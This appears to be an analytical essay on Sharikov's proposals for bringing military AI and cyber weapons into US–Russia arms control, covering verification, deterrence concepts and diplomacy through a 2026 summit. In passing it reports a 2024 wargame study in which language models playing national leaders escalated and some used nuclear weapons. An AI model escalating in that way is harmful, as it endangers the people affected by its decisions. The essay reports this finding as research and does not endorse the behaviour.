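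*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) gives a fuller picture of Russia and China than Sharikov had. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024. Its defence ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022, and AI is a priority in its arms programme for 2027–2033. China has published no strategy specifically on military AI. But in its 2017 national plan, which Sharikov left out, it set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in its 2019 defence policy it foresaw "intelligentised" warfare. These documents are better evidence of the two countries' ambitions than of whether they have working weapons.

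Puranen and Kukkola also find that all three powers consider "information supremacy" important, which is close to Sharikov's conclusion. But they add that the war in Ukraine has, at least for now, turned Russian military thinking back towards winning large conventional wars.

### Credible threats and secret weapons

In 2013 Sharikov wrote that governments could negotiate limits on cyber weapons only once the threat was credible. The nuclear powers made their threats credible through tests, inspections and each other's spies. But he also wrote that officially demonstrating a cyber weapon would mean losing the advantage. Many such weapons exploit a flaw in particular software, and a defender who sees the weapon can repair the flaw. Together, the two claims suggest that talks could never start, because a government could not make its threat credible without losing the advantage.

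Sharikov's own remedy was confidence-building between Moscow and Washington, which he thought would make the threat more credible. It is hard to see how, because even a country that trusts its rival's promises needs evidence that a weapon exists before it believes a threat to use it.

He also suggested that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, might have been an indirect American demonstration. This answer is stronger than he made it seem, because a weapon can leave its owner with a reputation even after it stops working. Software companies repaired the flaws that Stuxnet had used, so its makers lost those ways in, but every government had learned that somebody could reach machines with no connection to the internet.

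A government can also threaten to answer a cyberattack with other weapons, such as missiles, without revealing its cyber weapons. In the Valdai article, Sharikov cites Christopher Ford, an American arms-control official who refused to discuss limits on offensive cyber weapons but accepted that a cyberattack might be serious enough to fall under American nuclear doctrine. Threats of this kind are believable only against a catastrophic cyberattack, but such attacks matter most for strategic stability.

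The problem is also less severe for AI than for cyber weapons, because a program that finds flaws can keep finding new ones. At the final of DARPA's 2016 contest, teams showed in public that programs could find and repair flaws without human help. The software was written for the contest, so the demonstration revealed no secret way into a real network. A state could demonstrate a military system in the same way. Its rivals might copy the methods, but they could not eliminate the ability by updating their software.

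In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They suggest that great powers might not race for overwhelming AI because their rivals would sabotage the attempt. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the proposal as an example of the hype around military AI. The proposal also faces Sharikov's measurement problem, since a government has to see how close its rival is to overwhelming AI before it can decide when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is named after this difficulty.

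### Reading the same system in Moscow and Washington

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that the two governments mean different things by deterrence, though Sharikov writes as if they meant the same thing. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence centres on the threat of a response, whereas the Russian concept includes steps taken in advance, military and otherwise, in peace as well as war. She fears that software built on one of these ideas would misread a government acting on the other.

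Suppose during a crisis Russia moves some missile trucks out of their bases and begins jamming satellite signals. Its commanders may intend this as a warning. An American program that has learned to associate such moves with an attack rates the danger as high, and American forces raise their readiness. A Russian program then classifies the American response as preparation for a first strike, so the crisis worsens even though both programs worked as intended.

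This is plausible, but Zatsepina acknowledges that her argument is conceptual, and she does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. Her closest thing to experimental evidence is a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, who had language models play the leaders of rival countries. The models tended to escalate, and some used nuclear weapons. But the same model played every country in each run, so the escalation did not depend on a clash between Russian and Western ideas.

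Nadibaidze and Miotto's comparison of American and Russian debates suggests a simpler explanation. According to Zatsepina's summary, they found that Russian leaders often say their own systems will stay under human control, yet describe Western military AI as a threat to Russia and insist on catching up. This suggests that leaders' attitudes depend more on who owns the weapons than on the meaning of a word. Governments trust their own intentions and fear those of others, which is the ordinary security dilemma. The contrast between Western threats and Russian action is also less sharp in cyberspace, where persistent engagement involves acting in advance.

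In 2021, researchers at the Russian defence ministry wrote that decisions on strategic nuclear forces should "definitely" have support from AI, with the final decision left to officials. A Russian reader can take this as a promise of human control, while an American can just as reasonably take it as notice that AI will shape what those officials believe is happening. An American system for tracking vehicles would also be open to two readings, though Washington might consider it a conventional tool. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* identifies the effect of conventional AI-enabled weapons on nuclear forces and their command as one concern in the Russian literature.

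The two governments would probably interpret the same system differently, mostly because each would judge it by who owned it. Their different ideas of deterrence would make ambiguous signals even harder to interpret, and Russia makes some of its signals ambiguous on purpose. Its 2024 nuclear policy aims to keep an enemy uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation, though not about whether retaliation would come. Officials who think this way can make a threat while keeping the weapon hidden, and they have less reason than Sharikov supposed in 2013 to prove anything before talks begin.

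## Whether AI can be brought into US–Russia arms control

Sharikov thinks nobody can stop the development of military AI, but he thinks Washington and Moscow could still agree on rules for the arms race. His proposals are spread over four short texts, of which only the *Bulletin* article (2018) and its condensed version (2019) deal with AI. The other two are the Valdai article (2020) and a policy brief for RIAC and the EastWest Institute by McConnell, Sharikov and Smekalova (2017), *Suggestions on Russia-U.S. Cooperation in Cybersecurity*, much of which is about ordinary cybercrime.

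| Proposal | In the texts on AI | In the texts on cyber weapons only |
|---|---|---|
| Accept mutual vulnerability, as in the ABM Treaty | 2018, 2019 | 2020 |
| Do not attack nuclear command or other critical infrastructure | 2018, 2019 | 2017; 2020, as a list of forbidden targets |
| Publish part of each country's doctrine | 2019, for cyber weapons | 2017, 2020 |
| Define the threshold of war | No | 2020 |
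| Keep hotlines for incidents | No | 2017, 2020 |
| Hold Track 2 talks | 2019, with experts from several countries | 2017, between Russians and Americans |
| Keep military AI under state control | 2018 | No |

Only one of Sharikov's proposals, state control of military AI, is specifically about AI. The others are measures meant for cyber weapons that he extended to AI.

### The ABM Treaty as a model

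In the *Bulletin*, Sharikov suggests that policy makers and engineers look for vulnerabilities both countries could accept, as they accepted their vulnerability to missiles in 1972. The EastWest Institute version proposes the ABM Treaty as the basis for an agreement on "AI cyber weapons". Sharikov does not specify which vulnerabilities in either text.

The treaty let each country defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty banned any defence of the whole country, as well as interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could have guided interceptors.

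Each side checked the other's compliance without inspectors, mainly by satellite, and promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide anything from them. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down. This method worked because a radar of that size takes years to build and is very hard to hide. Engineers can change a program overnight, and satellites would see no difference in the building where they work.

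The negotiators of 1972 could also tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. An interceptor is of little use for attacking a city, but a program that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. Sharikov writes that the line between offence and defence in cyberspace is "very obscure".

A more basic problem is that the treaty was meant to keep retaliation certain, and retaliation requires a working command system. If the two governments left their command networks open to each other, they would make retaliation less certain. Anyone who found a hole in those networks could also exploit it, including the terrorist group in Sharikov's worst case, whereas only a country with missiles can exploit the lack of a missile defence.

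A closer parallel to the ABM Treaty for AI would protect the ability to retaliate, for instance by keeping submarine-hunting drones out of agreed patrol areas. Sharikov suggests nothing like this. In the Valdai article, he uses "artificial vulnerability" in a milder sense, to mean a mutual and reasonable reduction in secrecy about military cyber forces and how each country would use them. This is sensible, but it is ordinary transparency and has little to do with the treaty.

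Secrecy would also make an AI treaty less reassuring. Stefanovich observes in *The Indispensable Link* that in arms races over missile defence, a perceived imbalance often mattered much more than what the weapons could do. The ABM Treaty calmed such fears partly because each government could look at the other's sites.

### Verification

In 2018, Sharikov called verification of AI "nearly impossible". A year later he wrote that the two countries could hardly agree on verification provisions for AI, but that an agreement should include them because they are crucial. If he is right on both points, there will be no agreement. He may think a wider group of countries would find it easier to agree, though inspection is usually harder to negotiate with more parties.

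Sharikov's claim that every arms control agreement has had verification provisions is wrong, and dropping it opens a way to bring AI into arms control. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow each announced that they would withdraw many of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. In *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025) count these announcements as useful precedents but warn that confidence is hard to sustain without verification. They suggest combining a binding treaty that limits deployed strategic weapons with political commitments on AI.

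If the United States and Russia agreed that an officer must confirm any missile alarm raised by an algorithm, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors could watch an officer do this during an exercise, but they could not tell whether the software would skip that step later. Neither government would let its rival read the code, since that would help the rival deceive the system. A ban on nuclear tests is much easier to check because seismic stations in other countries can record an explosion.

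Some promises can hold without inspection because each side has its own reasons to keep them. Prudent commanders would want people to confirm alarms even without a rule requiring it, since no government wants a faulty algorithm to start a nuclear war. A limit on AI that finds an enemy's missiles would need inspection, because a side could gain an advantage by cheating and its rival would have to assume that it was doing so.

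### A pledge not to attack nuclear command

Sharikov's best proposal is a pledge by both countries not to use cyber weapons or AI against each other's critical infrastructure, above all nuclear command and control. He argues in the *Bulletin* that if an attack happened anyway, commanders would have "at least some guarantee that the attack is not official". They could then respond proportionately against whoever was responsible, without risking a nuclear war.

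The more a pledge reduces a rival state's attacks, the more a commander can infer from it about who is behind an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a pledge there would be 100 attacks on command networks over some period, 50 by the rival state and 50 by third parties. If the pledge cuts the state's attacks by 80 percent, the state makes 10 of the remaining 60, and the chance that any one attack is the state's falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If it cuts them by only 10 percent, the state still makes 45 of the 95 attacks, and the chance is about 47 percent, so the commander learns almost nothing from the pledge.

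Assuming equal numbers also favors the pledge, because a terrorist group would find it very hard to get into a closed military network. If the rival state made 90 of the 100 attacks and cut its own by 80 percent, it would still be responsible for 18 of the remaining 28, or 64 percent. A pledge would not restrain a government that had decided on a first strike, so it would be least informative in the sort of crisis Sharikov worries about. The better argument for the pledge is that it would reduce the number of attacks, whomever the commander blames for those that remain. In the first example, the total falls from 100 to 60.

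A pledge that allowed spying would leave commanders unsure of an intruder's purpose, because someone copying files can look just like someone preparing to cut communication links. PIR Center (2021), a Moscow institute that works on nuclear policy, published a call for the two countries to abandon all cyber operations against nuclear command and missile-warning systems. That rule would be clearer, but both countries' intelligence agencies would have to give up a valuable source.

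Sharikov's pledge also covers "critical infrastructure", which is probably too broad. In the 2017 brief, experts agreed that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure, but admitted that "the terms remain unclear" and recommended comparing the American and Russian lists. Sharikov's part of the brief mentions hospitals, electric grids, banks and nuclear facilities. McConnell points out in his part that a United Nations expert group had already written a non-binding norm against damaging such infrastructure. The group finished that text in mid-2015, and that December hackers cut off electricity to a large part of western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged GRU officers over the attack. A pledge confined to nuclear command would have a better chance, since each country depends on the other's command system to block false launch orders.

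### Thresholds, doctrines and hotlines

If the threshold of war were defined, both governments would know which cyberattacks permit a military response. Sharikov assumes that the American threshold is in a classified part of US strategy. Russia has no official threshold because it campaigns for a ban on cyber weapons, and he writes that it would have to recognise them as a class of weapon before it could set one. Publishing a threshold would also let attackers know how far they could safely go, a drawback Sharikov does not discuss.

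Sharikov proposes damage-based thresholds only for cyber weapons, but they would carry over to AI much better than the ABM Treaty would. A threshold such as a warning radar going offline for ten minutes applies equally whether a person or a program carries out the attack, and nobody has to count or inspect software.

Published doctrines would serve a similar purpose. In 2019 Sharikov asked the United States, Russia and China to reveal when they would and would not use cyber weapons. They would give up little by doing so, though a government can publish a doctrine and still leave the important conditions vague.

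Moscow and Washington set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and added one for cyber incidents in 2013. The 2017 brief recommends regular tests of a mutual warning system. Sharikov writes that the crisis in relations undid the progress made in 2013, but Fella and colleagues report that the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers still operate. The two countries could easily extend a hotline to cover AI, for instance to report that a drone near the other side's base has malfunctioned. It would help only if there was time to use it and the other side believed the message.

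### State control and Google's principles

In the *Bulletin*, Sharikov writes that military AI research must stay under the government's "total control", so that nobody can launch an attack without authority, and that it should be as transparent to civil society as possible. These aims conflict, as his own example shows. He welcomes the pressure that made Google give up its part in Project Maven in 2018. (He describes Maven as a project to develop a military drone, but it used AI to analyse drone footage.) Much of that pressure came from Google's own employees, who knew about the contract and could protest in public, as they probably could not have done in a secret state laboratory.

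Google then published a set of AI principles that reminded Sharikov of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. His other 2018 article notes that Google had written such rules while governments could not agree on any, and that it refused to make AI for new weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025. Sputnik's *Google AI's Weaponization Could Help Trigger 'Flash-Wars' Escalating Too Quickly to Stop* (2025) covered the change. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the story, but Google published the revised principles itself. A company can withdraw such a promise at any time, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows that a government may also punish a company for keeping one.

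### Ford's objection and Stefanovich's smaller steps

Sharikov quotes the main American objection from Christopher Ford, the official who refused to discuss limits on offensive cyber weapons. Ford accused Russia and China of using the language of arms control to legitimise "oppressive controls over the political content of Internet". This charge reflects the wider Russian meaning of information security. Sharikov replies that the United States and Russia have very different priorities but could probably still negotiate common rules on military cyber weapons.

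This does not really answer Ford, who doubted Moscow's good faith. *New US Approaches to Risk Reduction in Cyberspace* (Sebekin and Storchilov, 2020) makes the opposite complaint, that Washington would do anything except what Russia suggested. Sharikov's own proposal, a pledge to leave nuclear command alone, would have been a better reply. It has no bearing on what people may publish online, so Washington could accept it without conceding anything on censorship. Moscow would have to keep the content of information out of the talks.

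Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at another institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, asks for less than Sharikov. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) recommends that governments start with unilateral statements of what they consider acceptable, what they will never accept, and what would lead to rapid escalation. He cites Russia's commitment not to be the first to place weapons in space as one precedent. Experts could meanwhile write a glossary for Track 2 talks, so that both sides mean the same thing by "artificial intelligence". He also wants some transparency about the chain of decisions between an operator and a weapon, and about how early-warning crews use software that advises them. This last idea addresses the danger of false data more directly than anything on Sharikov's list except the pledge.

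Stefanovich is much more critical of the American campaign for "meaningful human control" over AI in nuclear command. He calls it "rather cynical", because American commanders want AI in the nuclear field and the company Anduril is to supply software that processes data from military satellites, including early-warning satellites. The American policy is consistent, since a person can still make the decision when AI processes the data, but it offers no protection against false data. His own position is also awkward, because he objects that nuclear command is too sensitive for the Americans to press their views on it, yet he asks for openness about early warning, which is just as sensitive.

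### Diplomacy since 2020

Sharikov expected in November 2020 that a Democratic victory would make dialogue more likely, and for about a year he was right. The Biden administration extended New START for five years. In 2021 the two governments opened a Strategic Stability Dialogue, with a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a title broad enough to include cyber weapons and AI. According to IMEMO, Stefanovich's institute, the wider dialogue also included expert meetings on cybersecurity in Geneva, held under the two countries' security councils. The Strategic Stability Dialogue has not met since January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

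Retired American and Russian officers also held four online Track 2 discussions in 2020 and 2021, which Stepanova (2022) summarises. The EastWest Institute began the talks, and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, took them over. They covered emerging technologies and cybersecurity. China was also on the agenda, but the dialogue was between Americans and Russians, a narrower format than Sharikov had wanted.

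New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year without monitoring, and Trump said this sounded like a good idea. But in August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no dialogue was under way. In September the Kremlin's spokesman called arms control talks "long overdue" (The News International, *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?*, 2026).

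Negotiations on AI have had a little more success than those on warheads, though mostly between Washington and Beijing. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of that agreement. A year later the United States and Russia both voted against a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The votes suggest that any agreement will have to come from the nuclear powers themselves, which often resist rules that other countries write for them. They do not prove that either government wants AI to make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

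Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that cooperation may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in other parts of either field. A possible test of this emerged in November 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. They were preparing for a summit in Shenzhen, and negotiators had turned to AI after harder subjects such as Ukraine largely fell off the agenda.

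The summit on 19 November produced no such commitment. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) sums up the leaders' agreement in four points: reform of the United Nations, more fuel, limits on international courts, and the old statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. The leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said separately that he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were good. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told RT (2026) that there were no grounds yet for early talks between the three countries on nuclear disarmament. He was speaking about disarmament, so a separate promise on AI is still possible.
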